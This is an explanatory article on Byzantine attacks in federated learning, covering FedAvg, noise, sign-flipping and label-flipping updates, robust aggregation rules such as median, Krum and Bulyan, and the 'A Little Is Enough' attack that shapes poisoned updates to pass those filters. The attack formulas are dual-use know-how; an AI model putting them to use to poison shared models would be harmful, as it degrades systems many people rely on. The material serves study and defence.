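# Byzantine attacks on federated learning: how untargeted corrupted updates work, when they show, and how they differ from stealthier threats

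## Federated learning and what makes a client Byzantine

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. A central server maintains the shared model, called the global model. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the global model on its own data and sends the server an update, which is the difference between the trained copy and the model it started from. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. The researchers worked at Google and had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is private. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances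 and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from 25 institutions.

Federated learning protects privacy by keeping clients' training data hidden from the server, so the server cannot check that a client trained on its data honestly, or trained at all. A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, through malice or malfunction. In an untargeted attack, the client uses this freedom to make the global model worse for everyone. The server can look for trouble in the incoming updates and in the performance of the resulting global model.

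### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide each round into five steps. The server first picks some of the clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends the selected clients the current global model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Even a small image classifier in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 weights.

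In the third step, each client trains the model, usually by stochastic gradient descent. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, on a small batch of its own examples. It moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, then repeats this with the next batch. After one or more passes over its data, it sends its update to the server. The server, perhaps dropping the slowest clients, combines the updates using an aggregation rule and adds the result to the global model to complete the round.

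The standard aggregation rule is a weighted average. Write G<sub>t−1</sub> for the global model at the start of round t, W<sub>i</sub> for the model that client i has after training, and u<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> − G<sub>t−1</sub> for its update. If client i has n<sub>i</sub> training examples and S<sub>t</sub> is the set of clients in the round, the new global model is

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, u_i$$

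This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. The formula averages the clients' updates, while McMahan and colleagues average their models, but the result is the same because the fractions add up to one. Suppose three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples propose to change a certain weight by +0.10, +0.20 and −0.10. The server changes it by 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.11. It does the same calculation for every other weight, regardless of how the clients arrived at their numbers.

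Averaging the weights of separately trained networks is not guaranteed to produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore broadcasts the same weights to clients at the start of every round. Because all honest updates in a round start from these weights, the server can also sensibly compare them with one another.

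FedAvg was designed to reduce communication, and it does so greatly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary centralised training needed 197,500 steps to reach 86%, and in a federated system each step would take a round of communication. FedAvg remains the default. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen federated learning platforms from companies and universities, and all of them offer FedAvg.

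### Phones, institutions and uneven data

The two main kinds of federated learning are cross-device and cross-silo. Cross-device training runs on phones and similar devices. Avent and colleagues put a typical population at between a million and ten billion devices, from which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part in a training task only once, and 5% or more of the selected devices drop out of any round. Cross-silo training joins a few organisations, typically 2 to 100, which the server can identify individually and which can take part in every round. This difference matters to an attacker because one corrupt phone among millions may have no effect, whereas one corrupt hospital among ten supplies roughly a tenth of the updates in every round.

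Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. In both settings, the clients' data are usually non-IID because their distributions differ from client to client. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) distinguishes skew in the labels (hospitals specialise in different diseases), in the inputs (some clients have city photographs and others country ones) and in how much data each client has.

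Non-IID data make honest clients' updates diverge, because each client fits the model to its own examples. McMahan and colleagues measured how much this slows training by dividing the digit images among 100 clients in two ways. With the images shuffled, one configuration of FedAvg reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the same configuration took 229 rounds. Every client in that experiment was honest, but a client that held only threes and eights would send a very different update from one that held other digits.

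The updates can also reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple text model in which the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. The usual cryptographic defence is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing about any single one. FedAvg needs only the sum, so it is compatible with this protocol. But secure aggregation removes the first of the server's two observation points, because the server can no longer see individual updates. Some rules compare those updates to find the bad ones, and Avent and colleagues describe it as unclear which of these rules a server could still compute. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, seven of the fourteen platforms support secure aggregation, including only four of the nine industrial ones.

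### From generals to gradients

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which uses a story about an army to name a type of computer failure in which a broken component keeps sending conflicting information to different parts of the system. In the story, divisions of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, though some of them may be traitors. Lamport later recalled that the generals were originally Albanian, because Albania was then so closed that no Albanian seemed likely to object, until a colleague pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

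The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors, as Lamport and colleagues put it, "may do anything they wish". A solution must ensure that all loyal generals arrive at the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. The first condition is hard to meet because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. If senders fully control what their messages contain, a solution exists only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

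Federated learning mostly escapes that half of the problem, since every client reports to one server and researchers usually assume the server is reliable. The second condition remains. Lamport and colleagues found it hard to make precise because it requires a definition of a bad plan. They settled for a robust way of combining the generals' opinions, such as a majority vote, and observed that a few traitors can then swing the decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. Honest clients with non-IID data are often divided too, and subtler attacks do much of their damage within the range of that disagreement.

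The term entered machine learning by way of the data centre. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered a server and n worker machines, up to f of them Byzantine, that train a model together by stochastic gradient descent. A correct worker sends an estimate of the gradient that is right on average. A Byzantine worker sends any vector it likes, a vector being here just a list of numbers, one for each weight of the model. Blanchard and colleagues also grant the Byzantine workers full knowledge of the system, including the server's aggregation rule and the vectors of all the other workers, and allow them to conspire. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses a star for the arbitrary message. In federated terms, the message m<sub>i</sub> that the server receives from client i is

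$$m_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if client } i \text{ is honest} \\ \star & \text{if client } i \text{ is Byzantine} \end{cases}$$

where the star can stand for a different vector for every client and in every round. (The step from gradients to updates is a small one. A client that takes a single training step has an update equal to its gradient times a negative constant, and a client that trains for longer adds up many such steps.)

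The definition sets no limit on the size or direction of the vector, so a single Byzantine client can move a plain average to any value. It also doesn't require misbehaviour, only that the server can't rely on anything about the client. A Byzantine client may send honest updates for a hundred rounds and a ruinous one in the next, or it may send an update so close to an honest one that nobody could tell them apart.

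A client can count as Byzantine just for failing to respond. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* defines a machine that sends no message as faulty, and the server fills in an arbitrary value for it; Blanchard and colleagues fill in zero. Treating silence as a fault is reasonable for machines in a data center, but phone owners unplug their devices and walk out of wi-fi range, so the rule would label a fair share of ordinary clients Byzantine in every round. FedAvg instead averages whatever updates arrive.

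### Faults that look like attacks

The generals problem covers accidental faults as well as deliberate ones. Lamport and colleagues wrote about malfunctioning components, and Blanchard and colleagues begin their list of causes of Byzantine behaviour with stalled processes and biases in how data reach the workers. Avent and colleagues describe several similar accidents in federated learning. A bug in an app may invert the pixels of every image before training. A user may tap the wrong button and mislabel an example, or a cheap camera may produce blurred pictures that the software then enlarges. Network trouble can distort the update on its way to the server.

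In a data centre, an engineer could open the dataset and find the inverted images. A federated server receives only a vector, which is the same whether a bug or a saboteur swapped the labels. Avent and colleagues therefore treat such accidents as mild forms of poisoning, usually less damaging than deliberate attacks but potentially more common. A defence that withstands the worst an attacker can send will also withstand an accident, but one that withstands accidents may fail against an attacker who studies the server's filter and adjusts the vector to pass it.

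An honest client with unusual data can look as suspicious as a Byzantine one. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that methods which search for outlying updates may not reliably separate natural variation between clients from hostile behaviour. A server that filters strictly can exclude a clinic with unusual patients, even though the model may need that clinic's data most.

### Goals and routes of attack

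When the bad updates are deliberate, it helps to ask separately what the attacker wants and how the attacker gets it into the model.

An untargeted attack aims to lower the global model's accuracy across ordinary inputs. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs or classes and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a certain trigger or property. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a model labels a green car as a bird whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST. There, targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a small set of particular samples, while backdoor poisoning changes them on any sample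 that carries the trigger. It is simplest to treat a backdoor as one kind of targeted attack.

The NIST taxonomy sorts these goals under two older headings from computer security. Untargeted attacks violate availability, and targeted attacks and backdoors violate integrity. Availability normally means that a service is up, and a model under untargeted attack still answers every query, so the word needs some stretching. An example that Vassilev and colleagues give makes the sense clear. Researchers showed in 2008 that spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail could corrupt a filter that learned from it, until the filter blocked legitimate mail as well. Such a filter still runs, but its owner will switch it off. An integrity attack has the opposite character: the service goes on working for nearly everyone while it produces the errors that the attacker chose. (Privacy is a third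 heading, for attacks that extract information about the data or the model.)

The usual measure of an untargeted attack is its attack impact, which is the model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Both accuracies are measured on held-out data, which is not used in training. If a model would have reached 90% accuracy but reaches only 72% under attack, the attack impact is 18 points. Calculating it requires one training run with the attack and one without. An experimenter can do both, but the operator of a live system has only one run and must estimate the accuracy of the other. Attack impact is nearly useless for measuring backdoors, because a successful backdoor may have an attack impact of about zero.

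The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks is not always clear. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker might degrade a model for everybody except one favoured group of clients, which begins to resemble a targeted attack. Conversely, an attack on a particular input feature becomes untargeted if every example in the evaluation data has that feature. Whether an attack counts as targeted can therefore depend on the data used to measure the damage.

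As for the route, data poisoning corrupts a client's training data and leaves its training software alone, so that the client computes a genuine update from bad examples. Model poisoning alters or invents the update itself. Vassilev and colleagues note that data poisoning threatens every kind of machine learning, whereas model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning, where clients send model updates as a matter of course. Either route can serve any of the goals:

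| Goal | NIST heading | By data poisoning | By model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Availability | Replace labels at random | Send an update that drags the whole model off course |
| Targeted | Integrity | Label stop signs as speed limits | Enlarge an update that favours the chosen errors |
| Backdoor | Integrity | Add a mark to some images and change their labels | Send an update that ties the mark to the wrong label |

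Bad data lead to a bad update, so any effect an attacker can have on the global model through data poisoning is also possible through model poisoning. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but they knew of no formal proof. They also noted that many more clients may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially among phones. Feeding a phone bad examples is presumably easier than taking over the software that trains on them.

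Researchers disagree on where "Byzantine" belongs in this scheme. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use it for nearly all malicious or faulty behaviour by clients, including data poisoning, model poisoning, backdoors and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients. Chen and colleagues reserve it for untargeted attacks and treat backdoors as a separate category. Avent and colleagues define a Byzantine attack by the power to produce arbitrary output, regardless of the attacker's goal, but then treat it as the worst case of an untargeted attack.

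The disagreement matters because Avent and colleagues report that defences against untargeted attacks often fail to stop targeted ones, so a reader may wrongly assume that a defence against "Byzantine attacks" stops backdoors. In what follows, a "Byzantine client" is one that is free to send any update, while "untargeted attack" describes an attacker's goal. A client that invents an update to plant a backdoor is therefore a Byzantine client carrying out a targeted attack, and a client whose faulty software wrecks the global model is Byzantine but not an attacker.

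## Crude corrupted updates and the rules that filter them

FedAvg takes a weighted sum of the updates, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that no rule of this form can withstand even one Byzantine client. Let the server compute

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i u_i$$

with any fixed, non-zero weights λ<sub>i</sub>. Suppose that client n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

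$$u_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i u_i\Big)$$

The server multiplies the attacker's update by λ<sub>n</sub>, the honest terms cancel, and U is left. Changing the weights would not help, because the attacker divides by whatever weight it has. The server could give the attacker a weight of zero, but only if it already knew which client was the attacker.

In a simple example, ten clients send updates for one weight of the model, and all count equally in the average. Nine are honest and send 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which add up to 9. An attacker controls the tenth and wants an average of −5. The ten numbers must then add up to −50, so the attacker sends −59. The attacker needs to know the honest updates only to hit −5 exactly. If it assumes they add up to 9 when they really add up to 9.5, the average is −4.95, which is just as damaging. In a real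 model, the attacker does the same for every weight at once.

### Noise, reversed signs and wrong labels

An attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need a target, and the simplest method is to send random noise. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, replaced six of 20 gradients with random vectors whose entries had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200. Although such noise cancels out in the long run, the average of the 20 vectors in a single round still contains noise with a standard deviation of about 24 in every weight, and plain averaging failed the test.

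A sign-flipping client trains normally and then sends the negative of its update, which pushes the model towards higher error. This takes no knowledge of what the other clients send, as Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. The attack is also fairly weak. If one client in ten sends −1 where the others send 1, the average falls to 0.8, which only slows training. To reverse the average, A attackers facing B honest clients must also scale up their updates by a factor of more than B/A, which is nine for one attacker in ten and four for two in ten. An attacker who can see everyone's gradients may instead send a large negative multiple of their sum, which Xie and colleagues call the omniscient attack.

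Flipping labels is a form of data poisoning. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) divided a standard set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and changed every label y on two of them to 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9. The two machines computed their gradients as usual. Under plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, an attack impact of 11.2 points from 5% of the machines.

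That is a lot of damage, but far less than the same two machines could do by inventing their gradients. The reason is easiest to see in softmax regression, the kind of classifier in that test. For an input a, the gradient for the weights of class k is

$$(p_k-y_k)\,a$$

where p<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the model gives to class k, and y<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. The factor in brackets always lies between −1 and 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "3" for an image of a 3, the correct label produces a factor of −0.3 for that class, and a false label changes it to 0.7. No label can make it 700. A client that invents its update can simply write 700.

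Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that in softmax regression with non-negative inputs such as pixel values, a gradient computed from false labels stays within a fixed distance of the average honest gradient, however many labels the attacker changes. They have no proof for neural networks, but the distance also stayed bounded when they trained small ones on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tried a stronger attack, in which the poisoned client relabels each example as the class the current global model rates least likely. This makes the false class's factor in the gradient almost −1, which is about the largest size a label can give it.

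### Median and trimmed mean

Large invented updates lie far from the honest ones, and the classic robust aggregation rules exploit this distance in different ways.

With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' proposed values for each model weight separately and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of values is even. In the worked case, the ten sorted updates are −59, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. The middle two are 0.9 and 1.0, so the server moves the weight by 0.95. The result would be the same if the attacker sent −59,000 or 0.5, because only the attacker's place in the order matters. As long as fewer than half of the values are bad, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. Xie and colleagues therefore give its tolerance as the largest whole number below n/2, which is four clients out of ten.

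The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest fraction β of the values for each weight and averages the rest. With β = 0.1, the server drops −59 and also 1.5, which came from an honest client, and the remaining eight values average 0.94. Yin and colleagues' guarantee requires β to be at least the fraction of Byzantine clients and less than one half, but a server rarely knows that fraction. Setting β too low lets bad values into the average, and setting it too high discards honest information. The median has no such setting, but the proof that it reaches the best possible error rate requires each client to hold a lot of data, whereas the trimmed mean does well even with small local datasets.

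In the label-flipping test, both rules restored accuracy to nearly the 88.0% that averaging achieved without an attack. The median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. Two attackers working together could defeat a simpler version that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose that eight honest clients send 1, one attacker sends −80 and another sends −8. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance, and the −80 moves the average of the ten updates to −8, which is the second attacker's value. The total is 5,832 for that attacker and 6,642 for an honest client, so the server picks −8.

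Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 nearest others, where f is the number of Byzantine clients it wants to withstand, and adds up the squared distances to them. This sum is the update's score:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest }n-f-2}\|u_i-u_j\|^2$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With the two colluding attackers, f is 2 and each update has six neighbours. An honest client scores 0 because seven other honest clients sent the same value, while the attacker at −8 scores 486.

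With f = 1, Krum scores each of the original ten updates against its seven nearest neighbours. It returns 0.9, which has the lowest score, 0.21. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.23 each, the honest outlier 1.5 scores 2.09, and the attacker's −59 scores about 25,116. The 2017 proof requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows up to three Byzantine clients among ten.

Using a single client's update, as Krum does, defeats the purpose of having many clients, which is to average out their differences. When Xie and colleagues trained with no attackers, Krum was among the slowest rules to converge. It withstood the noise in their noise test but was still among the worst rules there. Comparing all pairs of updates also takes a lot of computation, since a round with 1,000 clients has almost half a million pairs.

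Krum also relies on most clients sending an update that is sound in every entry. Xie and colleagues consider network faults that corrupt a few entries in many different updates. If every update contains a bad value, Krum has to return a damaged one. The median still works if fewer than half of the values for each weight are bad.

Multi-Krum discards fewer updates than Krum because it averages m of them. In one version, the server runs Krum, sets aside the selected update, and repeats until it has m updates to average. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 9, the faster version drops only −59 from the ten updates and returns 1.0, exactly the average of the honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a guarantee for the repeated version and left the faster one as an open problem. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to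 Krum, but the problem stayed open for nine years, until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that the faster version is robust whenever fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine and m is at most n − f. Their proof also covers Krum, as the case m = 1, though with a score that counts one more neighbour than the 2017 definition.

### Bulyan and norm bounding

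El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, combined the two approaches in a rule called Bulyan. The server first uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f whole updates. Then, for each weight separately, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. The guarantee requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so Bulyan tolerates only one Byzantine client among ten and needs 11 clients to tolerate two. If the server selects the updates with the lowest Krum scores, as in Multi-Krum, it keeps eight of the ten example updates and drops −59 and the honest 1.5. It then averages the middle six, which gives 0.93.

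Norm bounding keeps the average and limits the length (the norm) of each update. The server chooses a maximum length τ and shrinks any longer update to fit:

$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|u_i\|}\right)$$

With τ = 1.5, the attacker's −59 becomes −1.5, the honest updates stay the same, and the average is 0.75. This rule has no threshold for the number of bad clients. Each client can change the average by at most 2τ/n, whatever it sends, and the damage grows steadily with the number of attackers. In the example, attackers could reverse the sign of the average if they made up more than 40% of the clients. Norm bounding doesn't restrict direction, so an attacker can always send an update of the permitted length that points the wrong way. Centred clipping generalises norm bounding by limiting each update's distance from a reference vector, such as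 one carried over from earlier rounds, instead of from zero.

| Rule | Result on the ten updates | Condition for the guarantee | Bad clients tolerated among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −5.00 | None possible | 0 |
| Median | 0.95 | f < n/2 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean (β = 0.1) | 0.94 | f/n ≤ β < 1/2 | 1 (up to 4 with a larger β) |
| Krum | 0.90 | 2f + 2 < n | 3 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 9) | 1.00 | f < n/2 and m ≤ n − f | 1 (up to 4 with a smaller m) |
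| Bulyan | 0.93 | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 |
| Norm bounding (τ = 1.5) | 0.75 | No threshold | Damage grows with each |

All six robust rules deal with −59 well enough. An attacker who knows the rule would of course send something less conspicuous.

### Convergence to a poor model

Blanchard and colleagues' original guarantee for Krum is that its output, on average, points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, so that each step tends to reduce the error. Their proof requires the true gradient to be long enough compared with the noise in the honest clients' estimates of it. For ten clients, one of them Byzantine, the gradient has to be about 4.8 times as long as the typical error of an honest estimate for the proof to apply.

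This may well hold early in training. But the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a point where no small change would improve it, while the noise does not. Once the gradient is small enough relative to the noise, the attackers can hide their influence in the noise. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the error may still be high. It also assumes IID data.

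El Mhamdi and colleagues argued that convergence of this kind is not enough, because in a model with many weights an attacker can steer training to a flat region where the model is useless. This is possible because small differences across many weights add up to a large distance. Suppose that two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each of a million weights. The distance between them is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. An attacker can copy one of these updates and change a single weight by 1, a thousand times the normal variation, and the result will be no farther from the original than the other honest update is. Krum compares only these overall distances, so it can't detect the change. Bulyan's second stage is designed to catch it by comparing the values for each weight separately.

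Bulyan has had mixed results in experiments. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) found that it did not consistently beat either of its two components, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. It prevented the total collapses that occurred when an attack got past one component entirely, but its first stage also removed honest clients, which made Bulyan worse than the trimmed mean alone under some attacks. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) found that attacks tailored to Krum can also carry over to Bulyan.

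The error guarantees for the median and trimmed mean can also weaken as the number of weights grows. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that their good error rates depend on strong assumptions about how each entry of the gradient varies. Under a weaker assumption, their worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of weights. For the small image classifier of McMahan and colleagues, which has 1.66 million weights, that square root is about 1,290. The median does much better than this worst case in experiments, but the theory does not explain why.

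Some error is unavoidable even when the clients' data are IID. Yin and colleagues showed that with n clients, k examples on each and a fraction α of them Byzantine, no algorithm can be sure of an error smaller than roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

Recruiting more clients reduces only the second term. Suppose a tenth of the clients are Byzantine and each client has 100 examples. Ignoring constants, the first term is 0.01 whether there are a thousand clients or a million, while the second falls from 0.003 to 0.0001. Only more data per client or a smaller fraction of attackers would reduce the first term.

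Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's accuracy in a single round as the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. On the ten updates above, this ratio is 0.19 for Krum and 675 for plain averaging. A rule's robustness coefficient is the largest ratio that any set of updates can produce, so lower is better. The coefficient is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, and it is infinite for averaging.

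With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, that universal minimum is 0.125. Bareilles and colleagues prove that Krum's coefficient lies between 1.2 and 6.6, and that of Multi-Krum with m = 90 between 0.5 and 2.6. These ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, but they do put a much lower upper bound on its worst case. In this setting, Multi-Krum's upper bound is below Krum's only when the server averages at least 39 updates (m ≥ 39). The lower bound of 0.5 also means that Multi-Krum with m = 90 cannot reach the theoretical minimum.

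### The limit set by uneven data

The robustness coefficient, multiplied by the variance of the honest updates, bounds the rule's error. If honest clients all sent the same update, a rule with a finite coefficient would make no error. With non-IID data, their updates differ widely, so even a good coefficient guarantees little.

The robust rules can fail without any attacker when data differ across clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which half of the clients send −1, the other half send +1, and one more client breaks the tie. The true average is about 0, but the median and Krum both return −1 or +1, because they are designed to select a typical client's value and no client's value is near the average.

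They then trained a digit classifier on 20 honest clients, with data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When each client's data came from the same mix, all the rules worked about equally well. When the data were non-IID, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and centred clipping did as well, but Krum reached 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits. Using the median as a precaution here would have lowered accuracy by 18 points, more than label flipping lowered it under plain averaging in the test by Yin and colleagues.

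Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with −1 and +1, groups of two average −1, 0 or +1. About half of them average 0, so the median is correctly 0. However, one bad update corrupts the average of its whole group. If two of 20 clients are Byzantine, groups of two can raise the bad fraction from 10% of the updates to 20% of the averages. Larger groups make the honest averages more alike, but the robust rule can then tolerate fewer Byzantine clients.

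No remedy of this sort can remove the problem completely. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the disagreement among honest clients with two numbers, G and B. Write g<sub>i</sub> for the gradient of honest client i, ḡ for the average of these gradients and h for the number of honest clients. At every possible setting of the model, the gradients must satisfy

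$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2$$

G covers disagreement that persists when the average gradient is zero, and B covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and one client's gradient is θ while another's is always 0. Their average is θ/2 and their variance is θ²/4, so G is 0 and B is 1.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result once the Byzantine fraction reaches

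$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

If B is 0, this is the familiar one half. If B is 1 it is one third, and if B is 2 it is one sixth. Below that fraction, some error remains, at least in proportion to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\;G^2$$

With 100 clients and B = 1, G² is multiplied by 0.14 when 10 clients are Byzantine and by 3 when 30 are, and the guarantee no longer holds at 34.

The proof uses two cases in which the server receives the same updates. One group of f clients pulls the model towards some distant point, another group of f pulls it towards zero, and the remaining clients pull it only weakly towards zero. The first group is Byzantine in one case, and the second group is Byzantine in the other. The server has to settle on one model for both cases, and that model will be wrong in one of them. No calculation on the updates alone can prevent this, because they contain no information about which group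 is Byzantine. A server with trusted data of its own can test the updates on that data, which gives it some outside evidence.

Because label flipping is a weak attack, plain averaging can handle it better than rules designed to resist corrupted updates. Peng and colleagues trained models on ten clients, one of which had flipped labels. When each client held a single class of images, averaging gave the highest accuracy of all the rules they tried, including the trimmed mean and centred clipping, and with neural networks the trimmed mean failed altogether. When only one client holds a class, a filter that discards that client may remove everything the model could have learned about the class, whereas a client with false labels has only a limited effect on the average. Peng and colleagues also show theoretically that when honest clients differ from one another about as much as the poisoned client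 differs from them, no rule can improve on averaging by more than a constant factor.

This is consistent with the earlier test in which averaging lost 11 points and the median lost less than one, because Yin and colleagues had divided their data at random. When Peng and colleagues did the same, averaging was again clearly the worst rule for softmax regression. Averaging also remains vulnerable in general, because a client that invents its update can still send −59. The best rule depends on how uneven the data are and on what the bad clients are able to do, and whoever runs the server may know neither. Yue and colleagues tested existing defences without giving the server the attackers' methods or their number, and found that each defence failed against at least one attack.

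## Updates crafted to resemble honest ones

In the running example, −59 stands out because the nine honest updates lie between 0.7 and 1.5. But honest clients train on different examples, so every filter has to tolerate some spread. An attacker can exploit that tolerance by sending an update in every round that lies within the honest spread but on the harmful side.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this idea into a formula. For each weight j of the model, let μ<sub>j</sub> be the mean of the honest clients' values and σ<sub>j</sub> their standard deviation. Every attacker sends

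$$u_j=\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j$$

Later versions often subtract zσ<sub>j</sub> instead. The attacker wants z to be as large as possible without giving up control of the median. With n clients, f of them attackers, the attackers fall short of a majority by

$$s=\left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2}+1\right\rfloor-f$$

They therefore need s honest clients whose values happen to lie even farther out than their own. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the limit on z is the point where

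$$\Phi(z)=\frac{n-s}{n}$$

and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

Suppose 24 of 50 clients are attackers. A majority is 26, so they need two honest clients beyond them. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations, so z = 1.75. (This is slightly generous, because only the 26 honest clients can lie out there. A reviewer's report from the conference NeurIPS (2019) gives a version of the formula that divides by the number of honest clients, which lowers z to 1.43.)

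The experiments had far fewer attackers than this example. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, the formula gives a z of only about 0.6, and the reviewer's version gives 0.36. Baruch and colleagues nevertheless used z = 1.5 with 12 attackers on handwritten digits, and z = 1 with 20% attackers on CIFAR-10. With values this large, the attackers no longer control the median over all clients, but the attack can still do harm. Bulyan also strengthens the attackers' position. If all 12 survive its first stage, they are 12 of the remaining 27, and the formula then allows a z of 1.45.

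A shift of one standard deviation can be harmful even though honest clients routinely deviate that far. Honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel out across clients and rounds, while the attackers' shift accumulates because it has the same sign every time.

The attackers also need little knowledge. Baruch and colleagues assume IID data, so the attackers can estimate the mean and the spread from the data of the clients they control. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) designed another attack in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* and found that attackers who used only their own data did at least as much damage as those who knew the honest gradients.

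### Why averaging did best

On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative falls, because the model reached only 59.6% without an attack and could not lose 66 points. A second experiment supports this reading. When they shifted every client's weights by one standard deviation, accuracy ended at 20.9%. Krum should do about as badly if it selects the attackers' update in every round, and a relative fall of 66% would leave it at 20.3%.

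| Rule | Shift of a typical weight per round | Reported relative fall | Accuracy left | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20.3% | 39 points |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 28.6% | 31 points |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 32.8% | 27 points |
| Average | 0.2σ | 28% | 42.9% | 17 points |

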